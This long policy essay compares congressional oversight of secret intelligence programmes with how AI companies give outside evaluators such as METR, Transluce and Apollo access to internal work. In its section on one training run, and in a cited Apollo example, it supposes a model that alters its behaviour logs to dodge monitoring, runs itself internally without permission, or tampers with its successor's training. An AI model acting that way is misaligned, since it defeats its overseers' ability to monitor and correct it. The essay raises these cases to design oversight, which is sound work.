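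The letter compared the programme to Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search large databases for signs of terrorism. Congress stopped funding that project about two months later, although some of the research reportedly continued under other names. Members could debate the Pentagon project because the press had reported it, but Rockefeller could not raise the NSA's programme even with most of his own committee.

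When The New York Times revealed the surveillance in December 2005, the administration argued that Congress had fully supported it. Rockefeller checked with Hayden that his letter contained nothing classified, then released it. Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, who had attended the same briefing, said senators had significant tools for influencing the executive, and "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools", according to The Washington Times (2005). Cheney later called Rockefeller's letter "a bit of a CYA letter", meaning one written to protect its author, and said nobody in the briefings had objected (The Hill's *Cheney Calls Rockefeller Wiretap Objection A ‘CYA’*).

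Roberts was partly right. Rockefeller is not known to have written a second letter, and he could have threatened to oppose the annual intelligence bill until he was allowed a lawyer. But he could not use several of the tools Roberts had in mind. The disclosure procedure, for instance, required the support of a majority of the committee, and 13 of its 15 members had not heard of the programme. The administration's conditions kept Rockefeller from telling them.

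The letter proved that he had not endorsed the programme, but there is no sign that it changed anything. The main change came from the Justice Department lawyers' revolt in March 2004. The members' briefings may have helped keep the programme going. According to the leaked history by the NSA's inspector general, Hayden continued it that month partly because the members he had just briefed supported it. Some of them disputed having supported it, but an official who wants to continue a programme may easily take members' silence as consent.

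Rockefeller gained real power only after the Democrats won the Senate in November 2006 and he became chairman. The 2008 surveillance law tightened the rule that agencies must follow the statute. It also protected companies from lawsuits over the help they had given the NSA.

### Wyden's hints and Clapper's answer

Wyden's whole committee knew about the programme that worried him. Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. A secret court had interpreted it as also allowing the NSA to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long.

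On 26 May 2011, as the Senate was about to extend section 215 of the Patriot Act for four years, Senator Ron Wyden warned that when Americans learned how the government had secretly interpreted the act, "they will be stunned and they will be angry" (Senator Ron Wyden's office, 2011). He accepted that agencies must hide their sources and methods but argued that the law itself should never be secret. He and Udall had proposed an amendment requiring the attorney general to publish the government's legal interpretation without describing any particular programme. They set it aside in return for a committee hearing, and the extension passed by 72 votes to 23.

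In 2012 the two senators complained to the attorney general that a process promised in 2009 for releasing important court opinions had produced "literally zero results", according to *Secret Law*, a chronology of Wyden's warnings. All these hints were accurate but too vague to start a public debate, because few listeners could tell what they should be angry about.

Wyden then tried to get an answer on the record. At a public hearing on 12 March 2013, he asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. Clapper replied, "No, sir," and, when pressed, "Not wittingly." The answer was false. Wyden said in *Wyden Statement Responding to Director Clapper's Statements About Collection on Americans* (2013) that he had sent the question a day ahead and given Clapper's office a chance to amend the answer afterwards.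 PolitiFact reports that Clapper's staff declined to correct it publicly until Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked the programme that June. Clapper at first defended his answer, then apologised and called it "clearly erroneous", and he remained in his job until 2017.

An article in Lawfare treated the question as a trap. It argued that Wyden knew the truth and that Clapper could only reveal a secret, mislead the public or ask to answer in private, which would have given the secret away. The article also said Wyden was under an oath of secrecy too. The Senate imposes no such oath on its members, but its rules did bar him from giving details. Clapper had a day to prepare, so he could have refused to discuss the subject in public, even if it would have aroused suspicion.

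The other members of the committee also knew the answer was false. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Clapper “Lie,” and the Senate Intelligence Committee* argues that they became complicit by leaving it uncorrected. They could have warned that the hearing's record contained errors without identifying them. This criticism seems right, because Clapper had misled the public, which had no other way to find out.

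Snowden said Clapper's statements had helped motivate him, according to Texas Public Radio (2013). So Wyden's question may have contributed to the disclosure, though Wyden could not have planned this. Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015.

### The argument that cleared oversight restrains secret power

The argument has four premises:

1. Agencies tell overseers about the programmes that matter.
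2. Overseers understand what they hear.
3. They have a motive to object when something is wrong.
4. They have means of objecting that work.

There is decent evidence that agencies tell the committees a great deal, especially since the CIA began reviewing its operations for reportable matters in 1996. The strongest evidence against this is that most members did not hear about some programmes for years. Committees also may not pass on what they learn. In 2011 the House intelligence committee did not share a classified description of the phone records programme that the administration had prepared for all members, so many of them voted on section 215 without having read it.

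The Senate's study of CIA interrogation shows that a committee's staff can understand millions of pages if they have enough time. Amy Zegart, a political scientist, argues in *Eyes on Spies* (2011) that Congress usually lacks expertise in intelligence, partly because it has limited how long members may serve on the intelligence committees and divided control of the intelligence budget among several committees. Rockefeller's career fits her account. When he joined the Senate committee in 2001, its rules limited members to eight years and all but one of its Democrats were new. Two years later he and Roberts led it, each with two years' experience. The Senate has since dropped the limit.

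Zegart also doubts that members have much motive to oversee intelligence well. A senator who looks after farmers can expect their votes, but few voters reward good oversight of spies, and members cannot boast about secret work. Rockefeller's colleagues gave him a standing ovation for his letter, but only once he published it, almost two and a half years after writing it. Some members do object without an obvious reward, even to their own party. In 2006 Arlen Specter, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote publicly to Cheney that the administration had rejected the practice of getting judges' approval before surveillance. He added that criticising his own party was "neither pleasant nor easy".

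The political theorist Rahul Sagar raises a different objection in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), which is that an overseer who accepts a secret programme shares the blame if it comes out, and so has a reason to help hide it. The public cannot tell a vigilant committee from a complicit one, because both work in secret. Sagar concludes that leaks remain necessary, but he also sees dangers in them, since leakers are unelected and may have private motives. He thinks a leak is justified only if it exposes clear wrongdoing and reveals no more than necessary, and he wants leakers to identify themselves.

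The end of the email programme is the best evidence that overseers can act effectively in secret. The objection is that a member acting alone can usually do little more than complain, while the stronger options need a majority and often publicity. But the public record probably understates how often private complaints work, because it contains leaked programmes that committees had failed to stop, but few that an agency quietly dropped after a senator complained. The email case became public only because of Snowden's leaks.

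All four premises have to hold for the same programme. If each held for 80 per cent of programmes, independently of the others, all four would hold for only 41 per cent. In practice, the premises tend to fail together. When a president tells only eight members of Congress, those members have no experts to consult, share the blame, and cannot ask colleagues for votes. But oversight can restrain an agency without anyone objecting, if officials drop a plan because they would have to explain it to Congress. That effect leaves almost no public evidence, so it is easy to underestimate or exaggerate.

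### Restraint from outside Congress

Jack Goldsmith, who headed the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel in 2003 and 2004, is more optimistic in *Power and Constraint* (2012), partly because he counts many more overseers. He argues that presidents became more accountable after 2001 because courts, inspectors general, government lawyers, journalists and campaign groups all watched them and forced changes. In his view, President Obama kept many of his predecessor's counterterrorism policies because Congress and the courts had already corrected and approved them.

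The events of March 2004 support Goldsmith, since lawyers inside the government achieved what the briefed members of Congress had not. But when his book came out, the phone records programme was still secret, and judges had approved it and both intelligence committees knew about it. Goldsmith could answer that a leak, lawsuits and a new law eventually ended it. He and Sagar agree that the press matters a great deal, and differ mainly on whether a system that needs illegal leaks is working.

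In *Secrecy Surrogates* (2020), the law professor Ashley Deeks accepts that committees, courts and leakers provide only limited checks, but thinks other bodies that learn government secrets can add checks that do not depend on leaks. These bodies include technology companies and local governments, which now receive classified information to help them protect elections and computer networks. A company has its own engineers and lawyers, and an agency that needs its cooperation has to listen to its objections.

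There is historical reason to doubt that companies will resist secret surveillance. For 30 years telegraph companies gave the NSA and its predecessor access to Americans' telegrams under Project Shamrock, which a Senate committee exposed in 1975. Phone companies later helped with the warrantless surveillance. A company may object to a programme that would anger its customers, but it has little reason to do so while it expects the programme to stay secret. Wyden said the 2005 disclosure had made many companies more reluctant to cooperate, which suggests that companies are a better check once a programme has leaked.

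### What a change of majority alters

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026 (Curlee, 2026, *After Good Faith*). *House Democrats to investigate Trump’s handling of US spy agencies* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Jim Himes, who is due to chair the House intelligence committee from January, plans to investigate the firing of intelligence officers, relations with contractors and covert action abroad. It adds that the Republican Congress had scrutinised the agencies little in the previous two years. Himes had seen an official survey in which intelligence staff described political pressure before the election, and the new majority will let his party demand records and compel witnesses to testify (NPR, 2026, *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list*). Senate Democrats will also control confirmation hearings for the heads of the security agencies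 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Dem lawmakers vow inquest into CISA cuts, intel policy*).

Rockefeller's experience was similar. In January 2006 he asked Roberts to investigate the NSA's surveillance but did not get an investigation, and a year later he was chairman himself. Oversight that depends on which party has the majority is likely to be weakest when a president's allies run Congress. It can also be unreliable under the opposition, which has more reason to look for wrongdoing but also more reason to exaggerate it, and the president's supporters can dismiss what it finds. The House committee's votes in January 2018 show that a majority friendly to the president can use disclosure for party purposes too.

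Surveillance also divides the parties internally. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported in November that some Democrats wanted to revive Section 702 through the annual defence bill, before the arrival of a new majority that would probably reform it. Two months earlier, the administration had missed a legal deadline to declassify a surveillance court opinion that might have strengthened the case for reform (Baratta, 2026, *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*). As in 2011, the public could not read a ruling relevant to the law Congress was debating.

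The new majority will still need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers, to pass any reform. But if Section 702 has not been revived by January, the majority can keep it lapsed by not passing a bill.

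## How access arrangements inside AI companies compare

Outsiders check secret work at AI companies at the companies' invitation. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on every leading AI company to give embedded assessors ongoing "employee-like access", and said Anthropic was committing to it immediately. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise. Both companies also joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes Amodei's pledge and objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority held by METR, the evaluator Amodei named.

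### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, a nonprofit, on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore lets evaluators see the material and publish their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff work on Anthropic's premises and equipment, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within predefined categories and decides what falls into them.

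METR published its first results on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, started on 12 August and held about fifteen interviews, without payment from Anthropic. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. This right was broader than the one it had described, possibly because much of the work came before the October announcement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions freely and listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's reading of it.

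METR's access led to a public disagreement with Anthropic. METR read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and agreed that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is good evidence that Anthropic tolerates mild criticism, though a finding that might delay a valuable product would be a harder test.

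Anthropic's other evaluators, including the consultancy Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluators or what they should see. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could help.

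### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive.

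*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public terms of access, and says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff have access to a handful of models and selected records of how OpenAI tests them. At least one of the models is for internal use only. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also get the full report, but the public version cannot include results about internal-only models.

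Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, which bar OpenAI from demanding a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has declined to attest. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and it is hard to call it oversight.

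Two days before Anthropic's announcement, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI, concerned about trade secrets, had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

### An auditor who answers to the board

Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, has proposed that AI companies set up internal audit teams, which are common in large firms. The auditors would be employees but would report directly to the board of directors, not to senior management. They would check whether the company's risk controls work and could receive complaints from colleagues. Such a team would not have to leave after six weeks, and the company would have less reason to fear that the auditors would give secrets to a competitor. Schuett accepts that managers might capture the auditors and that audits slow work down. The board could also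 ignore an alarming audit without anyone outside the company knowing.

OpenAI's directors may have more reason than most to act on bad news. California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before they let OpenAI restructure in 2025. The most important, according to the campaign Not For Private Gain (2026), requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they make safety and security decisions.

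| Question | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors | Proposed internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants access? | Anthropic | OpenAI, in separate agreements | The board |
| What does it cover? | Roughly what the company's own risk assessors see | An agreed scope, such as one training run | All risk controls |
| Who may refuse? | Anthropic | OpenAI; Transluce can appeal to a board committee | Ideally only the board |
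| Does anyone report refusals? | METR may disclose redactions and whether they mattered | Transluce will publish refusals; Apollo may explain its limits | The auditors tell the board |
| Who clears the overseer? | In practice Anthropic, which supplies the equipment | OpenAI, which approves Transluce's staff | The company, as employer |
| May the overseer publish? | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions and possible delay | No |
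| Who can end it? | Anthropic | OpenAI, and the pilots have end dates | The board |

### The closest government forms

An assessor who works inside an AI company most resembles a resident inspector. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes the idea as openly borrowed from the inspectors at civilian nuclear plants, while Anthropic prefers to compare METR to resident bank examiners. Like both kinds of inspector, METR sees work as it happens, but bank examiners and nuclear inspectors are backed by law. Even when the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board had only one member left, it could list the Energy Department's refusals in a report to Congress required by statute. METR can publish a complaint, but no one has a duty to respond to it.

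Anthropic's redaction rules are closer to those of Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, where the overseen side also makes the final decision on what to remove. The Prime Minister may remove only material that would harm the agencies' work, but Anthropic also removes material that would help its competitors, which could include almost anything of interest in a company's research records.

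Transluce's unredacted report to a board committee works like limited notice, since only a few named people receive the full version. Unlike the Gang of Eight, the committee is part of the organisation it oversees. OpenAI's agreement with California also lets the committee require safety measures, up to halting a model's release, a power the Gang of Eight lacks.

OpenAI also supplies the devices and infrastructure that Transluce's staff will use. Senate investigators similarly worked on the CIA's network, without a signed agreement about who could search it. OpenAI has good security reasons for keeping its secrets on its own machines, but the assessors need a written rule about who may read their notes.

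Internal audit at an AI company is most like an inspector general who reports to the head of the agency but not to Congress. It is less like Naval Reactors, because an auditor doesn't write the safety rules and can't stop an operation.

Apollo's attestation rule has no equivalent among the government bodies. An inspector general questions employees under oath and decides for herself how far to trust their answers. The rule protects OpenAI from garbled offhand remarks, but it also means that OpenAI must vouch for an employee's criticism before Apollo can publish it, unless Apollo finds other proof. The companies also have no equivalent of the British double lock, since no outsider has to approve a training run before it starts.

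Government inspectors also do not usually need the inspected body to invite them back. Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluation. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1 cannot stop a company from using future access to influence a current evaluation. Transluce and OpenAI already plan a broader assessment in early 2027, so Transluce has something to lose if its first report is harsh, although Transluce has made refusals unusually easy for readers to see.

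### Models that never leave the company

Testing a model just before release misses what the model does while only the company is using it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of a misaligned model that starts running itself inside the company without permission, or tampers with the training of its successor. Outsiders have had some access to models at this stage. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, but the pilot's assessment window was one month.

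The law adds a limited duty to inform. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The state gets no right to inspect the material behind those assessments. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which refers to both this Act and the EU's AI Act, covers internally deployed models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. The EU's Act lets the European Commission demand documents and evaluate general-purpose models itself, but it mainly covers models on the European market. California's Act also protects whistleblowers who report a substantial danger of catastrophe. This protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so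 it may not help an ordinary training engineer, and it probably does not cover METR's staff, who are not the developer's employees.

### One training run under five sets of rules

Suppose that on 1 March a company begins training a model with a new method and restricts the run to a compartment of twenty people, with good reason, since a rival could copy the method from a single slide. On 22 March monitoring software reports that the model has altered the logs of its behaviour. The team fixes the fault and continues training. Training ends on 31 May, and from June the company uses the model to write code for its successor.

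Under a Gang of Eight rule, the company would tell eight named overseers about the run before 1 March. Their colleagues would learn that a restricted project existed, and perhaps that it involved training. The eight would hear about the logs only if the company considered the incident a significant change. After 180 days, in late August, the company could renew the restriction by explaining why it was still essential. By then it would have been using the model for almost three months, and the eight could not have vetoed any of this.

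An inspector general would not be told about the run on 1 March. Once she knew about it, she could demand every record of it. She might find it in May by auditing the company's computers, because a large run would keep thousands of chips busy on an unnamed project and would be hard to hide. She would learn of it sooner if one of the twenty complained to her. If the complaint came on 23 March, the timetable for urgent concerns would give her until 6 April to judge whether it was credible, and the chief executive until 13 April to forward it to Congress. She would be entitled to the original alert, not a summary by the team that had dismissed it. If the chief executive had a denial clause and used it, he would have to tell Congress why.

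The nuclear safety board's statute would allow inspectors to work in the building. Within a few weeks they would probably notice that twenty people had stopped talking about their work. They could ask for everything the board considered necessary, including drafts, and the company could turn away an inspector only if she lacked a clearance or did not need the information. By the end of April they might have read the alert. The board could then recommend that the company not use the model until it understood why the logs had changed, and the company would have to accept or reject the recommendation in writing and publish its reasons. If the company refused access, the board would disclose this in its next six-monthly report. If the company stopped answering, as the Energy Department has done, the inspectors might still be waiting when training ended.

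A Naval Reactors design would get the information to a safety authority soonest. Its engineers would review the run before 1 March and write down their objections. They would receive a report about the altered logs as a matter of routine, and on-site staff could stop the run that day. But their director would also be responsible for delivering the model, and if she decided to continue, people outside the company might never learn about the decision.

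Under the present arrangements, whether an outside evaluator would see the alert depends on the company and on who is on the list. METR's access at Anthropic resembles that of the company's risk assessors. If one of them were among the twenty, METR would have a strong claim to be read in too, and might see the alert in March. If none were, METR could be as uninformed as they were. At OpenAI, METR would see the alert if the secret run were the one it had agreed to examine, because its access includes that run's monitoring records. The first phase covers no other run. Transluce's six weeks would have ended in January. If its staff had still been there and been given the model, they could have told the board committee about the logs, but not the public while the model stayed internal.

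California might receive a report by 6 April, because its Act gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and the company would be the first to judge whether it does. Otherwise the run might appear in a quarterly summary after June.

Neither company appears to have promised to tell its assessors when it creates a compartment. American intelligence agencies must notify Congress when they create a controlled access programme, and must also give it a yearly list of these programmes. A similar list, with a codename and headcount for each compartment, would let METR ask about the run in March without revealing the method.

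## Where the comparison between governments and AI companies fails

People who want outsiders to check secret work at AI companies often point to what governments already allow. The argument goes like this:

1. AI companies, like governments, have good reasons to hide some dangerous work.
2. Governments have let overseers see such work without ruinous leaks.
3. That access has done some good.
4. A company can reproduce the conditions that made it possible.

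Writers usually draw on only part of this precedent. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that civilian nuclear plants have federal inspectors on site with live monitoring data, and criticises AI regulation for following "the opposite principle". Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security* recommends the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal agency that reviewed the NSA's bulk collection of phone records, as a model for overseeing the government's own use of AI. The board also shows the weakness of such bodies, since President Trump left it without a quorum by removing three of its members in January 2025. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, compares leading AI companies to "private nuclear facilities or bioweapons labs". He wants the government to vet their staff and treat the riskiest models as state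 secrets, but he writes much more about preventing espionage than about oversight.

AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* rejects oversight by a small, secret group. It predicts that a company close to building AI as capable as the best human experts would tell the White House and few others about it. Officials would then avoid consulting many outside experts, because each one might leak. Its historical example is the Manhattan Project, which hid the atomic bomb from Congress but not from Soviet spies, although the War Department did tell a handful of congressional leaders in 1944, when it needed money. The paper proposes that companies publish their safety arguments and let at least 10,000 outside researchers test the models the companies use internally. Those researchers would probably find flaws that six embedded assessors would miss, but they would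 not see the company's internal messages or training logs, so the two kinds of access complement each other.

The first three premises hold up reasonably well, but the fourth is much more doubtful. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) points out that models only a company's staff can use are the first to develop skills useful for cyberattacks or designing bioweapons, so there is good reason to guard them. Overseers have sometimes leaked, but the known cases mostly embarrassed agencies. British inspectors made MI5 change how it managed an informant, and the American nuclear safety board got a poor safety plan for Pantex rewritten.

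| Subject | Government | AI company | Effect on the precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the overseer's rights | Statute | Contract or promise | Weakens it until a legislature acts |
| Penalty for leaking | Prison | Mostly dismissal or a lawsuit | Little effect |
| Leverage | Congress controls budgets and confirms appointments | The company can end the access, and may pay the overseer | Weakens it most |
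| Ultimate principals | Voters | Shareholders | Weakens it |
| Who gains from a leak | Mainly foreign enemies | Competitors too | Changes the design |
| Where staff can go | Few direct rivals | Competitors | Strengthens it slightly |
| What a thief can copy | Mostly information | A working model | Changes the design |
| Pace | Often years | Often months | Weakens periodic review and changes the design |
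| Constitutional claim to withhold | The president has one | Nothing comparable | Strengthens it |
| Records of access | Often incomplete | Detailed machine logs | Strengthens it |
| Access without a copy | Awkward for large files | Practical for weights | Strengthens it |
| Power to bind successors | Limited | Charters and contracts | Strengthens it if an outsider can enforce them |

### Rights and penalties

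*OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (Axios, April 2026) reported that the two companies had briefed House Homeland Security Committee staff on models that could help hackers, in one of the first such briefings. The CIA has a legal duty to keep the congressional committees that oversee it fully informed, but these companies could decide what to mention. CNAS (2025), a national security think tank, expects voluntary sharing with the government to prove insufficient as companies have more to lose from openness. That seems likely, since a company has most to lose when its latest model is very valuable or very worrying.

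A statute does not guarantee that an overseer will get access, as the nuclear safety board found in 2026, but it lets the overseer report a denial of access as a breach of the law. If a company lawfully ends an evaluator's contract, the evaluator has no breach to report. A legislature could change this. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed private verifiers, who would report to federal overseers.

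In *Send Them In*, Leicht doubts that Congress will act soon and suggests that the White House instead tell companies to let in independent evaluators, which the companies would do to avoid a fight. He calls government by phone call "an objectionable state of affairs" but thinks it may be the only option. It could get evaluators access quickly, but a later call could end that access just as quickly.

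The difference in criminal penalties matters less than it seems. Members of Congress rarely reveal secrets in debate, although prosecutors could not charge them for it. Stealing a trade secret is also a federal crime, with a maximum sentence of 10 years, or 15 if the thief meant to benefit a foreign government. An evaluator who sold a training method to a competitor could therefore go to prison, but one who revealed it in a careless remark would probably only be fired or sued.

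Company secrets are in one way easier to report than government ones. A 2016 law protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official to report a suspected breach of the law, while an intelligence employee with a complaint may have to wait for the director's instructions before approaching Congress. But a reckless training run may not break any law, in which case the protection does not apply.

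### Money and control

Congress can cut an agency's budget and delay its nominees. Evaluators have no comparable power over AI companies and often depend on them. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* warns that, under the main American proposals for private verifiers, developers would typically choose and pay whoever certified them. METR took no payment for its recent assessment of Anthropic, but according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, it receives computing credits from companies it works with. An evaluator in that position could lose access and computing power after a harsh report.

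Companies can pay for their own oversight without being able to choose a lenient overseer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gets most of its budget from fees that the law requires nuclear companies to pay, but a plant's owner cannot switch to a more lenient regulator. AI companies could similarly pay into a common fund, and someone else could choose the evaluators. LawAI prefers compulsory liability insurance, because an insurer that underestimated the danger would lose its own money. That should work for accidents an insurer can afford, but much less well for a catastrophe that would bankrupt it.

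Leicht thinks evaluators will become more independent once the government requires companies to admit them. He accepts that they may still grow too friendly with the companies, and suggests rotating them. But a legal mandate is not enough to make overseers independent. Britain's parliamentary intelligence committee had one, yet the Cabinet Office controlled its staff and budget.

The overseers also ultimately answer to different people. An inspector general can report to elected members of Congress, whose voters might suffer if a programme went wrong. An internal auditor reports to a company's directors, who normally answer to shareholders, and most people whom a dangerous model could harm own no shares. OpenAI's directors must put its mission first in safety decisions, but the public does not elect them either. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* itself argues that "democratic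 governments—not private companies acting alone" must ultimately determine the rules.

Voters can at least replace elected overseers who do too little. An AI evaluator therefore needs to be able to report serious findings to a public body as well as to the board.

### Rivals, departing staff and stolen models

If the drone inspector leaked the report on the faulty charge, it might help a foreign enemy, but a training method leaked by an evaluator might also help a rival company. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that this risk makes developers reluctant to accept oversight, and that such a leak could speed up AI development generally. The possible speed-up gives even people who don't care about a company's profits a reason to protect its secrets.

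METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. It could use separate teams for the two companies and require a waiting period before anyone moved between them. METR would lose some expertise this way, since an evaluator who had seen both companies' safety measures would be better at spotting what either company lacked.

The AI Futures Project thinks rivals will race "pretty much as hard as they can" whether or not a company announces its progress. That may be true of announcements about what a model can do, but a leaked method could save a rival months of work.

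Commercial secrets may lose their value sooner than military ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a secret method that halves the computing power needed gives a company a lead of roughly eight months. The company could therefore agree that redactions protecting such methods would expire after, say, two years unless it could justify an extension, whereas American classified documents can stay secret for 25 years or longer.

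The companies' case for keeping evaluators out is weaker because their own employees can take secrets to competitors. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. Trade secret law still applies to a researcher who leaves, but her old employer cannot easily check which ideas she uses. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human sources as a highly feasible way for attackers at every level to obtain secrets. A few vetted evaluators add little to the risk that a company already accepts from its own researchers. But evaluators may also want jobs at these companies, so a waiting period is useful at AI companies too.

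Weights need a different safeguard, because a thief who copies them has a working model. Evaluators don't need to take the weights away, because they can question the model and examine its internal workings on the company's own servers, which can block large transfers. Investigators reading millions of paper documents may need to take some back to their own office, but evaluators have much less reason to remove a model. They do need to keep their own notes somewhere the company cannot search.

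### Months against years

The Senate's study of CIA interrogation took five years, and even routine checks, such as the nuclear safety board's reports on refusals, come only every six months. The AI Futures Project guesses that companies typically announce a new capability three to nine months after it first exists. If the gap were three months, a six-monthly review could easily miss the whole period in which only insiders knew about the capability.

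AI research also lacks the stages that overseers use to track other projects. Just Security's *Artificial Intelligence in the Intelligence Community* observes that traditional measures suit purchases such as satellites and buildings, which have definite budgets and milestones. AI developers move back and forth between activities, and may learn only later whether a milestone mattered. Overseers might therefore learn very little about a project's safety by asking whether it is on schedule.

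Because AI companies work faster than governments, they need evaluators who are already in place. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. Only continuous checks would reliably catch a problem that appeared and disappeared between visits. Leicht complains that evaluators had just six days to investigate after one recent incident.

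Someone also needs the power to stop work before the argument is settled. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a paper on safeguards for a possible government-led AI project, proposes letting any member of the technical staff halt a training run immediately. They might have to justify the halt within an hour, and a longer pause would need approval from more senior people. The paper acknowledges that a saboteur could abuse this power, but with these limits a false alarm would cause only a short delay.

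Governments can report quickly when they want to. The same proposal describes CRITIC, a system the United States set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, delivery times to the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one. Officials chose not to tell members of Congress about some programmes for years, so an AI company could not blame a similar delay on technology.

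### Where companies are easier to oversee

The president can claim a constitutional power to control national security secrets, and officials have used that claim against both Congress and inspectors. AI companies have no equivalent power, though the Constitution gives them some protection. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if a business refuses to let them in, and companies may object if the government takes their trade secrets without compensation. But these protections mainly limit how the government inspects, and Congress could require an AI company to admit inspectors without first resolving a dispute over the president's powers as commander in chief.

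Computers also record much of an AI company's work automatically. Logs can show who opened a file, which chips were running and when someone changed a safety filter. A log that the CIA could not alter would have shown the Senate's investigators at once that the agency had removed documents in 2010. An AI company could send copies of its logs to an outside body as it creates them, so that neither an employee nor a misaligned model could later delete the only copy. Logs would still not record decisions made in person, and an evaluator would need software to search the logs.

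Companies can make promises that are harder to undo than a president's. A president can revoke most of a predecessor's orders, and Congress can repeal its own laws. A company can give auditors rights in its charter or in a contract with an outsider. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes internal auditors who are meant to have unrestricted access to the company's information. But if the board can rewrite the charter, it can abolish the auditors. A contract is stronger if the outsider has the right to sue and can afford to.

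Some American defence contractors already have directors with duties to the government. When a foreign owner could influence a company that handles classified work, the government may require outside directors or similar representatives. *FOCI Roles and Responsibilities* explains that they must sit on a security committee and make sure the government hears of known attempts to break the company's security agreement. This is good evidence that a private company can work with insiders who have a duty to inform an outsider. But the companies accept these directors because they want government contracts, and the directors' job is to protect secrets. An AI company would need a similarly strong reason to accept directors who reported dangerous training runs.

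### Classified work inside an AI company

In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to provide its models for the Pentagon's classified systems. The Pentagon can classify what it does with the models, and OpenAI has its own secrets about how it trained them and how it filters requests. An overseer would need access to both sets of secrets to understand the whole arrangement.

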